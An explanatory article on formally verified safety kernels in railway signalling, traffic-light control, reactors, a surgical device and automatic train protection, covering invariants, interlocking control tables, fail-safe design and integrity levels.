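# Formally verified safety kernels in railway signalling and flight control

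## What a safety kernel is and why it is kept small

A safety kernel is a small component that every dangerous command must pass through. It enforces a stated safety property whatever the rest of the system does. Railway signalling and aircraft flight control systems both contain components of roughly this kind, although engineers in both fields mostly use other names for them. The kernel is kept small because engineers can hope to prove mathematically that a small component behaves correctly in every case, which they can seldom do for the much larger software around it.

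Suppose a dispatcher's computer requests a route to send an express onto the main line, but a freight train already holds a route over the same points (the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another). The request goes to the interlocking, the signalling system that allows a proceed signal only when the route is correctly set, locked and free of conflicts. The interlocking rejects the request, and the express's signal stays red. It makes no difference whether the dispatcher misread a screen or the timetable software has a bug, because the dispatcher's computer can reach the signal only through the interlocking.

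Suppose an aircraft is losing speed and its autopilot, set to hold altitude, keeps commanding the nose higher. Past a certain angle to the oncoming air, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. A simpler check between the autopilot and the control surfaces compares the measured angle with a limit and passes on only as much of the command as the limit allows. The check doesn't need the flight plan or the reason for the manoeuvre, but it does depend on a sensor on the outside of the aircraft to measure the angle.

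### The basic terms

Both components exist to prevent hazards. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1994), a survey of how different engineering traditions treat critical systems, defines hazards as states of the controlled system that can lead to an accident. Its example is air traffic control, where the accident is a mid-air collision. Whether a collision happens depends partly on how alert the pilots are, which no computer on the ground controls. The designers therefore define the hazard as two aircraft coming too close, say within two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

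In *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, Knight and Wika identified the rules a kernel would have to enforce in two real systems: an experimental brain surgery device that uses electric coils to steer a small magnet through the brain, and a research reactor at the University of Virginia. They found 42 rules for the first and 43 for the second, most of them very simple. For example, the coil currents must go to zero if the magnet moves faster than 2 millimetres per second, and the reactor's control rods must not withdraw faster than 1.5 millimetres per second. In their design, every command to a device passes through the kernel, so the rules hold regardless of what the application software does. Other designs called safety kernels provide safety services that work only if the application calls them properly, so a kernel of that sort would not have stopped the dispatcher's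 faulty request.

The surrounding system is all the software, sensors and people outside the kernel, which the kernel does not assume will behave correctly. *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) points out that designers of security kernels go further and suppose that a malicious adversary wrote the rest. The input layer is the part of the surrounding system, both hardware and software, that turns raw signals, such as an electric current in a rail or the air pressure in a tube, into the values the kernel reads.

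A fail-safe state is one that the system can enter at any time and safely stay in. On a railway, this means signals at red and trains stopped. Having such a state makes the designer's job far easier, because the kernel can respond to almost any doubt by entering it. Aircraft in flight have no such state, and Rushby gives flight control as the classic case in which there is no safe alternative to normal service.

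An integrity level sets how rarely a safety function may fail and how rigorously its developers must work. The highest level is SIL 4 in railways and level A in aviation. Level A applies to software whose malfunction could prevent continued safe flight and landing.

Formal verification means showing by machine-checked mathematics that a model or program satisfies a precise specification in every case the model covers. ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026), in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, contrast it with testing and simulation, which yield only partial or probabilistic evidence. Often the thing to prove is an invariant, a statement about the system's state that is true at the start and stays true after every possible step. Ammann's traffic lights supply a good one. In normal operation, for any two directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ whose traffic would collide,

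$$\text{light}(d_1) = \text{Red} \;\lor\; \text{light}(d_2) = \text{Red}$$

In words, at least one of the two shows red. The proof does not have to follow the lights through a day of traffic. It checks the starting state, and then it checks each operation the kernel offers: if the statement held before the operation, does it hold afterwards? Turning a light green is the dangerous operation, and the kernel performs it only once every conflicting light has been red for a set clearance time. If every operation passes, no sequence of operations can break the statement, however long or perverse. (Ammann made his argument on paper, without a theorem prover, so it falls short of formal verification in the full sense.)

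### Safety kernels and separation kernels

A safety kernel is easy to confuse with a separation kernel, which is an operating-system kernel that keeps programs on one processor from affecting each other's memory and timing. Rushby (1981) introduced the idea of a separation kernel in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*. He wanted a single processor to behave as if each program had its own machine, with only the connections the designer had specified between machines. He insisted that any policy about what may travel over those connections be enforced outside the kernel.

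One of his examples shows what a separation kernel enforces and what it leaves to other components. An encryption device sits between a computer and a network. One component handles the users' plain text, another handles the network, and messages travel from the first to the second through an encryption unit. The two components must also exchange unencrypted packet headers, so a bypass line joins them, with a small censor that lets through only what looks like legitimate header traffic. The censor is small enough to verify, unlike the plain-text component. If all of this runs on one processor, the separation kernel guarantees that no other channel exists between the two sides. It has no rule about headers, so if the censor were removed and the bypass left open, the kernel would still work correctly, but secrets could reach the network unencrypted.

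The censor is the part that resembles a safety kernel, since it holds the rule about what may pass. A safety kernel that shares a processor with untrusted programs needs protection from them, and a separation kernel can stop them from overwriting its memory or using up its processor time.

### Why size matters

According to Ammann, the source code of a traffic light controller in the mid-1990s could exceed 10 megabytes, because it had to handle traffic sensors, network messages, a front panel and emergency vehicles demanding right of way. But the safety property he wanted his kernel to enforce consisted of only four statements.

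The effort of proving a program correct depends on how many different things it can do, and that number grows much faster than the code. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no variables has about a million possible states, and one with 40 has about a trillion. Interactions between components add to the effort, because a proof about one component relies on assumptions about every other component that can access its data. Ten components form 45 pairs that might affect each other, and a hundred form 4,950. Rushby argues in his survey that safety benefits from few, simple and known interactions, though he concedes that no experiment could refute this claim.

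In 1994 Knight and Wika saw no hope of verifying everything in a large safety-critical system. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and ter Beek and colleagues describe decades of industrial use of formal methods in railways. They cite a survey of 328 research papers in which about two fifths of the studies dealt with interlockings. But the known problems they list still include the explosion in the number of states and the expertise the methods require. Small programs can also be incorrect. Ammann mentions a comparison of verification techniques in which researchers built several variants of a traffic-light controller, and most contained hidden safety-critical faults.

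It would be simpler to test the whole system for long enough, and for modest reliability targets that works. For the most critical functions it fails on arithmetic. Requirements there often lie between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-12}$ failures per hour. Suppose a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, and the testers began with no opinion about its failure rate. Then the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

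$$\frac{n}{n+t}$$

which is one half when $t = n$. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the testers must therefore first see a billion hours without failure, and Rushby converts that into a little over 114,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 114 years, in test conditions that matched real ones. A single year of flawless testing leaves odds of about one in 114,000.

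One way engineers have tried to get around this is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and put their outputs to a vote. If the versions failed independently, the chance of a joint failure would be tiny, but experiments have found that they fail together too often to assume independence. Engineers would then have to measure the rate of joint failures, which again means looking for extremely rare events. Combining a shorter test with a good development record does not help much either, because the test can confirm a failure rate near one in a billion only for someone who already believed the rate was that low.

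So regulators have had to rely mostly on examining how the software was designed and built. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an airliner with computers in its flight controls, even though the authority's head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted that it could not establish "to a fully verifiable level" that the software had no errors. *Design for Validation*, a conference paper on flight-critical computers, quotes him calling this unsatisfactory but a fact of life. Under the aviation guideline DO-178B, which Rushby quotes, developing software to integrity level A does not give it a reliability figure. A proof does not give one either, but it can establish whether one precisely stated property holds in every case in the model. Keeping the kernel small makes such a proof practical to attempt.

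### Where the idea came from

Security kernels came before safety kernels. In 1972 the Anderson panel, an advisory group to the US Air Force, proposed a single isolated mechanism to check every access to data. It had to be small enough to analyse completely and impossible for other software to bypass or tamper with. A security kernel is a stripped-down operating system that tries to meet these requirements.

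The usual security rule forbade a highly classified program to alter less classified files, but a print program has to read files of every secrecy classification and delete them after printing. Designers exempted the print program and called it a "trusted process". Other exemptions followed, and each added to the software that had to be verified. In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, Rushby (1984) complained that security kernels tended to be "rather large, complex, and unstructured".

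Nuclear engineers had meanwhile developed protection systems, which compare measurements from the plant with set limits and shut the reactor down when certain combinations of measurements go out of range. Rushby's survey gives an example from the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson. The obvious program starts with every measurement marked as normal and then marks those beyond their limits as "tripped". If it stalls halfway, the measurements it hasn't checked still count as normal, and the reactor may keep running when it should stop. A safer program starts with every measurement marked as tripped and clears each one only after finding it within its limit. A stall may then cause a false intervention, in which the safety system acts when there is no danger, costing the operator money but harming nobody.

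Researchers proposed building kernels for safety in the 1980s. *Building Safe Software* (Leveson, 1986) argues for shrinking the part of the software that can affect safety and limiting the authority of the rest, partly with techniques that security engineers had devised against deliberate attack. In the same year, at a symposium in Glasgow, Rushby considered whether a kernel could guarantee safety as it guarantees security. The published version, *Kernels for Safety?* (Rushby, 1989), concludes that a kernel can rule out certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not, but is little use against faults of omission, in which a system fails to do something it should. For example, an interlocking can keep a signal from showing green at the wrong moment, but it cannot make the dispatcher's computer request a route, so it cannot ensure that trains run.

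Attempts to build such kernels soon ran into practical limits. In *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, Wika and Knight (1994) concluded from their work on the surgical device that the kernel would have to run alongside large amounts of possibly unreliable software, including system software. To keep their prototype small, they also planned for it to enforce only six of the twelve classes of rule they had identified, those most closely tied to the operation of the devices.

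### What the proof does not reach

Even a complete proof is about a model, which may not fit the real system. Rushby cites an analysis of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft that suggests how much this matters. Integration and system testing found 197 faults with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, of which three were coding errors and 194 were errors in the specifications of functions and interfaces. The imbalance is hard to dismiss, although two spacecraft are a small sample and disciplined programming had presumably removed most of the coding errors before this testing.

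The weakest part of a safety kernel's model is usually its inputs. The proof of an interlocking can establish that no signal shows green while the value for the track ahead reads "occupied", but not that the value reads "occupied" whenever a train is there. If the detection equipment reports an occupied track as clear, which railway engineers call a wrong-side failure, the interlocking will behave as proved and let a second train in. In the aircraft, a sensor stuck at a high angle would lead the check to hold the nose down when the pilots need it up. The model can also be wrong about outputs. Ammann notes that a short circuit can light two conflicting green lamps even though the controller sent a correct sequence of commands.

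A missing input is easier to handle than a wrong one, at least where a fail-safe state exists. One of Knight and Wika's rules for the surgical device sets the coil currents to zero if the vision system stops detecting the magnet while it is moving. No such rule helps when the vision system reports a plausible but wrong position. Proving more about the kernel doesn't help either, because the same number can be correct in one case and wrong in another. Detecting the error takes evidence from elsewhere, such as a second sensor or a physical limit on how far a train can travel in a second. Each such check must also be built and trusted, and putting it inside the kernel makes the kernel larger.

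## Deciding which dangers a kernel can prevent

No kernel can prevent some hazards, even if it is proved correct, so developers have to work out which hazards a kernel can prevent before they specify it. Rushby gave them a basis for doing so in *Kernels for Safety?*, where he concluded that a kernel can rule out certain faults of commission. He explained in a later survey that this is because a kernel influences the software above it only through the facilities it does not provide. If the kernel offers no operation that turns two conflicting traffic lights green, and programs have no other way to control the lamps, then no program can turn them both green.

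A kernel can also block one operation until another has happened. In Rushby's "ready, aim, fire" example, the kernel can refuse to run the firing program until the aiming program has run, but it can't ensure that the aiming program pointed the weapon at the right target. If a kernel offers only one way to do something, Rushby regards any good behaviour that results as a side effect of denying the other ways.

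### The formal statement

Ammann, who designed his traffic-light kernel to try out Rushby's idea, gives the condition that a kernel must satisfy:

$$\forall \alpha \in op^{*} :\; P(\alpha)$$

Here $P$ is the safety property, and $op$ is the set of all operations that anything in the system can perform, whether inside the kernel or outside it. $op^*$ is the set of all finite sequences of those operations, in any order and with any repetitions, including the empty sequence. $\alpha$ is one such sequence, and $P(\alpha)$ means that the property holds after the system has carried out $\alpha$. $\forall$ means "for every". So the statement covers a program that makes the same forbidden request a thousand times, and one that issues commands at random.

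A kernel can meet this condition on its own only if it controls every variable in the safety property. "The kernel's latest command to the northbound lamp was red" qualifies, but "the northbound lamp is glowing red" does not, because a bulb can burn out without any command from the kernel.

The property must also be one that nothing outside the kernel can make false. Ammann's proof depends on the assumption that other software cannot write to the kernel's variables. On a shared processor, a separation kernel or similar protection must enforce this. A maintenance socket wired directly to the lamps would bypass the kernel without any change to its code.

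### Why duties to act are harder

The same formula explains why kernels have trouble with faults of omission. It covers every sequence, including the empty one, so $P$ must be true before anyone has done anything. "The northbound light has turned green" is false at that point, so no kernel can make it true of every sequence. The weakness of prohibitions is that a kernel can satisfy them all by doing nothing. Ammann's traffic lights start up flashing, and a kernel that left them flashing for ever would meet all his safety requirements. It might still cause accidents because, as he notes, interrupting a traffic light's service is also a safety concern.

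In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) later characterised exactly which security policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a system as it runs. Such a mechanism can use only what the system has done so far, so it can block a forbidden step when a program attempts it, but it can't determine whether a program that hasn't yet taken a required action ever will.

Adding a deadline to a requirement helps a little, because a breach then happens at a definite moment. Ammann mentions a rule that the software must order a reactor to shut down within some interval after a sensor reading passes a critical threshold. The rule is broken if the interval runs out before the order is given, so a kernel cannot enforce it just by refusing commands. The kernel has to order the shutdown itself, which requires a working processor, a power supply and equipment that responds.

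Where a fail-safe state exists, designers can often turn a duty into a prohibition. Suppose electromagnets hold a reactor's control rods above the core, and the rods drop unless the kernel renews the current every tenth of a second. The duty to drop the rods when cooling fails then becomes a ban on renewing the current unless the coolant reading is in range. The rods also drop if the kernel crashes. This design will cause some unnecessary shutdowns, which a reactor's owner can usually tolerate. It wouldn't work for an aircraft about to stall, because something has to lower the nose and then keep flying the aircraft.

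An action meant to restore safety can itself break a safety rule. Rushby describes a space probe with two radio transmitters that must be switched on either less than 30 seconds apart or more than 6 minutes apart. If the normal schedule switches on one transmitter and a fault-protection routine switches on the other two minutes later, the two-minute gap breaks the rule. A kernel's emergency actions therefore belong in $op$ with all other operations.

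### Ammann's traffic-light kernel

Ammann took his requirements from an American industry standard for traffic controllers. The kernel starts from a conflict relation, which lists the pairs of directions whose traffic could collide. The relation is symmetric, so if eastbound traffic conflicts with northbound traffic, then northbound also conflicts with eastbound. While working on the proofs, Ammann found that he also had to rule out a direction that conflicts with itself, because its light would have to stay red forever.

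For each direction, the kernel stores the colour of the light and the time it last changed. A traffic engineer chooses how long the yellow must last, from 3 to 25.5 seconds, and how long the light must then stay red before conflicting traffic may go, from 0 to 25.5 seconds. Ammann calls this second period the red clearance. The rest of the controller can change the lights only by requesting one of seven operations.

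| Operation | When the kernel performs it |
|---|---|
| Turn a light yellow | The light is green |
| Turn a light red | The light has been yellow for its full yellow time |
| Turn a light green | The light is red, and every conflicting light has been red for its full clearance time |
| Begin automatic flashing | Every light has been red for its full clearance time |
| Register an error | Always; the lights go to start-up flashing |
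| Clear an error | The lights have flashed for a minimum period, between 6 and 16 seconds |
| Begin normal operation | The lights are in automatic flashing, or in start-up flashing with no error; every light turns red |

The first four operations also require the controller to be in normal operation. Ammann's invariant that at least one of any two conflicting lights is red applies in normal operation and in automatic flashing, but not in start-up flashing, which serves as the fail-safe state. His other three requirements restrict changes: a light may not leave yellow too early, may not leave red before the conflicting directions have cleared, and may not leave the error state before the minimum flashing period ends. In symbols, the kernel turns a red light for direction $d$ green only if, for every direction $d'$ that conflicts with $d$,

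$$\text{light}(d') = \text{Red} \;\land\; \text{clock} - \text{lastchanged}(d') \ge \text{RedClearance}(d')$$

Suppose the east–west direction has a yellow time of 4 seconds and a red clearance of 2 seconds. The controller turns the east–west light yellow at time zero. The kernel will not turn it red until 4 seconds have passed, and will not turn the north–south light green until 6 seconds have passed. If a bug makes the controller request the north–south green after 5 seconds, the kernel blocks the request.

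Traffic lights already had a hardware monitor, separate from the controller, that forces the lights into a safe state such as flashing when it detects conflicting signals or intervals that are too short. The monitor would accept the 5-second change because it applies one minimum, 2.6 seconds, to every direction at every intersection. The standard keeps that figure low because drivers will not put up with long delays everywhere. The kernel, by contrast, stores the times the engineer chose for this intersection.

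Ammann still wanted both the kernel and the monitor. The kernel can suppress a bad command before it leaves the controller, give the software a chance to recover, and record the event as a software defect. When the monitor intervenes, drivers see the lights fail, and the cause may be unclear because a short circuit can produce the same conflict as a bug. But only the monitor can detect a short circuit, because it checks the signals themselves, while the kernel's rule covers only the colours it has commanded. The monitor also handles voltage spikes and power cuts, which no rule about commands could cover.

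Ammann considered how the kernel would handle requests from a faulty traffic-light program that Leveson, Cha and Shimeall had published. The program could turn the north–south light straight from green to red. The kernel would block this change because the light had not been yellow first. Leveson and her colleagues had found the fault by working backwards from the hazard through the code, a method that can miss faults. The kernel would catch every violation of its four requirements when the program attempted it, including violations caused by undiscovered faults.

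The standard sets a minimum green time, and Ammann's first draft of the kernel prevented a light from turning yellow before that time was up. He removed the check because a short green is not dangerous, and because the check could have blocked a request from an approaching fire engine, which may need the lights to change early. Every prohibition in a kernel risks blocking a necessary action, so a rule should be included only if it prevents a hazard.

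The kernel still relies on a few things it cannot check. If an engineer leaves a pair of conflicting directions out of the conflict relation, the kernel can turn both lights green without violating its specification. If the clock runs fast, it may count 6 seconds when only 5 have passed.

### The surgical device and the reactor

A kernel suits traffic lights unusually well because almost all the rules concern the kernel's own commands. The brain surgery device and research reactor that Knight and Wika studied are more typical in that many of their rules depend on measurements. For six of those rules, the table separates what a kernel could determine on its own from what it would have to assume. To "scram" a reactor is to shut it down by quickly inserting the control rods.

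| Rule | What the kernel can settle | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Request between −100 and +100 amperes from a coil's current controller | The requested current | The controller delivers that current |
| Keep an X-ray source off for 0.2 seconds before switching it on | The order and timing of commands | The clock is right and the source obeys |
| Keep the total X-ray dose in an operation below 100 millirem | Which exposures to permit | The dose from each exposure |
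| Before moving the magnet, check that the currents will push it within 5 degrees of the desired direction | That the check takes place | The magnet's position and the model of the magnetic field |
| Set the coil currents to zero if the magnet moves faster than 2 millimetres per second | The command to the coils | The magnet's speed, worked out from X-ray images |
| Scram the reactor if coolant flow falls below 3,400 litres per minute | The command to the rods | The flow reading |

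*Development of a Software Safety Process* (Knight, 1993) lists ways in which the X-ray equipment could fail. An imaging unit might return no image, an outdated image, or one in which dead pixels look like objects. An outdated image is especially dangerous for the speed rule, because a magnet that appears in the same place in two successive images has an apparent speed of zero, however fast it is moving. The kernel would then leave the currents on, even though it was enforcing the rule correctly.

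An X-ray source could also fail in the "on" position. The kernel could block further exposures, but the current one would continue until the power was cut, so enforcing the dose limit requires a switch that works even when the source does not respond to commands. Knight warns that a badly displayed image could lead the surgeon to injure the patient. The surgeon might then order a movement that breaks none of the rules about current, direction or speed, and a kernel that guards only the devices would allow it.

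The rules can also conflict. Setting the coil currents to zero protects the patient, but Knight notes that the wrong kind of change in current can make the superconducting coils quench (suddenly lose their superconductivity) and can damage the cooling equipment. The designers therefore have to decide how quickly the kernel may cut the current and which of the two dangers takes priority.

Two of Knight and Wika's reactor rules are duties of the difficult kind. One requires adjusting the regulating rod's position at least once per second, based on the reactor's power. The other requires the reactor to respond when someone changes its control settings. A kernel could make the adjustment itself, but it would have to contain control software, which would make it larger. No kernel can make a reactor respond. In both cases, a small kernel can detect the failure and scram the reactor, which prevents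 the accident but interrupts the service.

Knight and Wika left half of their classes of rule out of the prototype because they judged that enforcing them would bring smaller benefits and make the kernel harder to check, more expensive and slower. In *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, a 1995 dissertation based on the same two systems, Wika concluded that a kernel could feasibly enforce a significant set of rules directly related to how devices operate, and do so reliably despite certain component failures. *Enforcing safety policies in advanced digital reactor control systems*, a 1994 abstract on the reactor work, describes compliance as assured whatever "the majority of the software" does, provided the kernel itself operates correctly.

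This evidence of feasibility comes from two research systems at one university. The reactor study had just begun in 1994, and its list of rules was preliminary. Neither system provides the years of service data needed to measure how often a kernel prevents accidents or intervenes unnecessarily.

### A procedure for sorting hazards

Engineers can sort the hazards of a new system by listing them, writing each as a predicate (a statement that is either true or false of the system) and marking every variable in it that the kernel does not control. For each marked variable, they then either redesign the system or record an assumption. A railway level crossing makes a good exercise. Rushby uses one to illustrate timing requirements, and the hazard is a car and a train on the crossing at the same time. As a predicate, the property to preserve is

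$$\neg(\text{train on crossing} \;\land\; \text{car on crossing})$$

The kernel controls neither vehicle, so the engineers mark both variables. In Rushby's example, a controller lowers a gate across the road shortly before the train arrives. Suppose a sensor detects the train 1,000 metres away, the fastest train travels at 40 metres per second and the gate takes 10 seconds to close. The train could arrive in 25 seconds, so the controller must start lowering the gate within 15 seconds. If the gate jams, the train arrives at an open crossing.

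A redesign can turn the duty into a prohibition. If a signal protects the crossing, the kernel can keep the signal at red until the gate is down:

$$\text{signal} = \text{Proceed} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{gate reading} = \text{Down}$$

Under the new predicate, the signal may show proceed only while the gate is down, so a gate that jams open stops the train. The kernel controls the signal but relies on a sensor for the gate's position, so that reading must still be marked as an assumption. The engineers must also ask which operations could make the predicate false. One is raising the gate while the signal shows proceed, so commands to the gate motor have to pass through the kernel too. A person could also lift the gate by hand. The kernel could then return the signal to red, but a train that has already passed the signal, or is too close to stop, would carry on, so the gate needs a lock.

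Rushby cites a defence standard that ranks the remedies for a hazard: first changing the specification or the design, then safety features and warning devices, and last special operating and training procedures. He adds that a safety feature can create hazards of its own, as when a fire-suppression system goes off by accident. A lock on the gate could likewise trap a car on the crossing.

When redesign cannot remove a danger, engineers record an assumption that it will not occur. At this crossing, they would have to assume that the sensor never reports a raised gate as down, that trains stop at red signals and that no car is between the gates when they close. The last assumption is hard to check without a camera or some other obstacle detector, and relying on that detector would require further assumptions.

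Knight's framework has engineers write such assumptions down. It requires three specifications for every component, covering what the component does, what others may assume about its behaviour if it fails, and what it must do when other components fail. For the gate sensor, engineers might specify that a broken wire always produces the reading "not down". Anyone who later replaces the sensor can then see that the new one must fail in the same way, because the crossing depends on it.

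## Separating the kernel in a railway

At the level crossing, the kernel controlled one signal and one gate. An interlocking applies the same kind of rule to every signal and set of points in a station or junction, at integrity level SIL 4. *Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021) lists the conditions an interlocking must establish before a train may pass over points. The points must be correctly set and locked, and must stay locked while the train has authority to move over them. No conflicting movement may have authority. Every track section the train may enter must be clear, and something must stop vehicles on converging tracks from straying into the train's path.

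### A junction with two routes

Suppose a branch line joins a main line and all trains run in one direction, towards the junction. Track equipment detects whether a train is on each of three sections. M is the main line before the junction, B is the branch before the junction, and J contains the points and the line beyond them as far as the next signal. Signal 1 stands at the end of M and signal 2 at the end of B. The points connect M to J in their normal position and B to J in their reverse position.

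Engineers write the conditions for each route in a control table:

| Route | Starts at | Points | Must be clear | Locks out | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signal 1 | Normal | J | Route 2 | The train has entered J and left it |
| 2 | Signal 2 | Reverse | J | Route 1 | The train has entered J and left it |

An express is approaching on M and a freight train on B, and the dispatcher requests route 1 for the express. Vu, Haxthausen and Peleska (2017), in *Formal Modelling and Verification of Interlocking Systems Featuring Sequential Release*, describe the procedure that new Danish interlockings follow. At this junction it would go like this:

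1. The interlocking records the request. Nothing on the track moves yet.
2. It checks that J is clear and that route 2 is neither locked nor being set up. If either check fails, signal 1 stays red.
3. It holds signal 2 at red and commands the points to move to normal.
4. Once detectors at the points report that the rails have arrived, it locks route 1 and turns signal 1 green.
5. When the express enters J, the interlocking turns signal 1 back to red so that no other train can follow.
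6. When the express has passed the next signal and left J, the interlocking releases route 1. The freight train can now have route 2.

Step 4 depends on the detected position because a motor can fail halfway through a movement. Vu and colleagues therefore model the commanded and actual positions as separate variables, and the actual position has a third value for points that are between the other two positions. The logic locks the points by blocking any further command to them, and a mechanical lock at the track keeps the rails from shifting under a moving train.

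The dispatcher may want to cancel route 1 after signal 1 has turned green. If the express is still far away, the interlocking can turn the signal red and release the route at once. If the express is already on M, it may be too close to stop, and releasing the points could let them move beneath it. In this case, many railways use approach locking, which turns the signal red immediately but keeps the points locked until the train has passed or has had time to stop. This is why the interlocking needs to detect trains on M and B, although neither section has to be clear.

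Busier junctions often use sequential release, in which the interlocking frees each part of a route as soon as the train has left it. A second train can then cross the points while the first is still on the rest of its route. This increases capacity, but the interlocking must track every section separately, which makes it harder to verify.

The "locks out" column is almost redundant here because the two routes need the points in opposite positions. But routes for trains running towards each other on the same track may need all the points in the same position, and then only the table prevents both routes from being set at once. Pachl's own example, a small junction with five sets of points and twelve routes, has an error in such an entry. The row for route 11-B1 excludes the opposing route 12-A1, but the row for 12-A1 excludes "11-A1", which does not exist. The misprint is harmless in a textbook,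 but an interlocking that checked only the requested route's row could grant 12-A1 while 11-B1 was set. The points would not prevent this because both routes need points 1 to 4 in the normal position.

Vu and colleagues built a checker that reports missing conflicts of this kind. SYSTRA's *SafeCap* checks signalling data against safety rules. In trials on data that was not in service, it found planted errors, known errors and some that nobody had noticed. Some of the error types it detected would have let points move under a train. The control table therefore belongs inside the kernel, together with the program that reads it.

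### What may cross the boundary

Timetabling, route-setting software and dispatcher screens are outside the kernel. They determine which train should go first, and they can act on the signals and points only by requesting routes. ter Beek and colleagues note that many tasks of these supervision systems are not safety critical, because other equipment protects against the hazards. The systems can still halt traffic, for example by leaving two trains each waiting for a track that the other occupies. The interlocking will prevent a collision but will not resolve the deadlock.

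The interlocking at this junction needs only five Boolean facts from the track: whether M, B and J are occupied, whether the points are detected in normal, and whether they are detected in reverse. That gives 32 combinations. Signal 1 may turn green only in the four where J is clear and the points are detected in normal and not in reverse, whether or not M and B are occupied. Two detectors for the points are useful because if neither detects them, they may still be moving, and if both do, there is a fault.

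This narrow vocabulary makes isolation possible. A route request contains only the name of a route. The route-setting software cannot report that J is clear or that the points have moved, because those facts reach the interlocking separately, from equipment on the track. A bug in the timetable can therefore change only which requests arrive and when, and the interlocking must be safe for every sequence of requests anyway. In the execution model that Vu and colleagues use, inputs also cannot change halfway through a decision, because the interlocking repeats a cycle of reading its inputs, working out its decision and then writing its outputs.

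Some rules are harder to assign to either the kernel or the software outside it. For example, a railway may want freight trains to enter a tunnel only when the line beyond it is clear, so that they never have to stop inside. To enforce this, the interlocking would have to distinguish freight trains from other trains, which it can't do from the five facts. Either the kernel gets a new input that someone has to make trustworthy, or the rule stays in the unverified software outside the kernel.

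The same boundary could constrain an AI route-setter. In *Autonomous Route Setting (AnRS) conceptual studies*, Lamm, Parrilla Ayuso and Díaz Serrano (2025) propose one for driverless railways, designed to work through existing interlocking interfaces. If the route-setter could only request routes, a bad choice would cause delay, but the interlocking would still block an unsafe route.

Besides requesting routes, human dispatchers may release a stuck route by hand or authorise a train to pass a red signal when equipment fails, after checking for themselves that it is safe. Pachl describes these procedures as bypassing safety functions "under staff responsibility". The kernel no longer guarantees safety during them, so the argument that an automated route-setter is harmless would not apply to one that had the dispatcher's emergency powers.

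Another boundary lies between the interlocking and the equipment it controls. European railway infrastructure managers are developing standard interfaces for this boundary in a consortium called EULYNX. Rasheeq and Salunkhe's *Formal Verification of EULYNX Models Using Event-B and RODIN* explains that Deutsche Bahn wants to separate the life cycle of the interlocking's core from that of the field equipment, so that it can replace a point motor without depending on the original supplier. The interface specification must therefore include the kernel's assumptions about the motor, as with the replacement gate sensor at the level crossing.

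### Why red is a safe answer

Because red signals are the railway's fail-safe state, engineers design the interlocking's inputs so that most faults look like danger. A traditional track circuit sends a current along the rails of a section to hold up a relay. A train's axles short-circuit the rails, the relay drops, and the section reads as occupied. A broken wire or a dead power supply also makes the relay drop. (Rusty or dirty rails can defeat the circuit in the dangerous direction.)

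If the circuit in J fails in the safe way, neither route can be set, and both trains wait although the junction is empty. This false intervention may cause long delays.

A red signal cannot stop a runaway wagon, so where wagons stand on a converging track, a railway may install a device that derails them before they reach the protected route. The interlocking also cannot make a driver brake, so enforcing braking requires a second kernel on the train.

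### Automatic train protection

Automatic train protection compares the train's speed and position with its permitted limits and applies the brakes if the train exceeds them. In a simple model, if the train is $d$ metres from the point where it must stop, and its brakes can reliably slow it by $b$ metres per second every second, its speed must satisfy

$$v \le \sqrt{2bd}$$

With $b = 0.5$, the limit is 40 metres per second at a distance of 1,600 metres, 20 at 400 metres, and zero at the stopping point. A train travelling at a steady 30 metres per second reaches its limit 900 metres from the stopping point. If it has not started slowing by then, the system must brake. A real system intervenes somewhat earlier to allow for gradients, measurement errors and the time the brakes take to act.

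The comparison does not depend on the driver's identity or intentions. The result is the same for a sleeping driver and a program with a wrong timetable if the train is moving at the same speed in the same place. The system can also do little harm because it can cut the motors and apply the brakes but cannot make the train go faster.

Its limits come from the signalling system. Some versions receive data only at fixed points along the track. A train warned of a red signal must then keep slowing down until it reaches the next data point, even if the signal turns green. This is safe but delays the train, and railways can add data points to reduce the delay. Other versions receive data continuously. The new Danish interlockings have no physical signals and send the equivalent of red or green by radio to a computer on the train, as part of the European Train Control System (ETCS).

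### How far this protects an automated train

Engineers in R2DATO, a project of the European research partnership Europe's Rail, examined on paper whether driving software needs its own safety standard if train protection works whoever is driving. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste and Viacava, 2025), the project's deliverable D8.3, revised in December 2025, covers trains with an attendant but no driver, and trains with no staff on board who could drive them.

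The analysis covers three modules. The driving module controls the motors, brakes and doors. The processing module responds to incidents in place of a driver or attendant, and the repository exchanges data with the trackside. The specification assumed that the driving module could have "Basic Integrity", a grade below SIL 1. This would save money and keep the module compatible with existing designs that have a driver in the cab.

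For each output of each function, the analysts worked out what would happen if it were missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. They then set a tolerable failure rate based on the worst credible accident. The limit is $10^{-9}$ failures per hour for an accident that could kill many people, and $10^{-7}$ for one that could kill someone but would affect very few people. Finally, they relaxed the rate wherever an independent barrier, such as train protection, would prevent the accident or make it less likely or less severe.

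These are some of the results for the driving module, with the integrity levels that follow from the analysts' conversion scale:

| Function | Tolerable failures per hour | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| Determine the maximum authorised speed | No impact | None required |
| Stop exactly at the intended location | Above $10^{-4}$ | Basic Integrity |
| Compute operational speed and acceleration | $10^{-6}$ | SIL 1 |
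| Check departure conditions | $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | SIL 2 |
| Regulate traction and braking | $10^{-7}$ | SIL 2 |
| Request the holding brake | $10^{-7}$ | SIL 2 |
| Start opening the doors | $10^{-9}$ | SIL 4 |

In the top row, the barrier works as intended. The driving module calculates how fast the train can go without triggering train protection, and if that speed is too high, train protection brakes the train. But seven of the module's fourteen functions need more than Basic Integrity, and Foreste and Viacava could not conclude that the assumed grade was suitable. The rates are design targets, so they do not measure how often such software fails.

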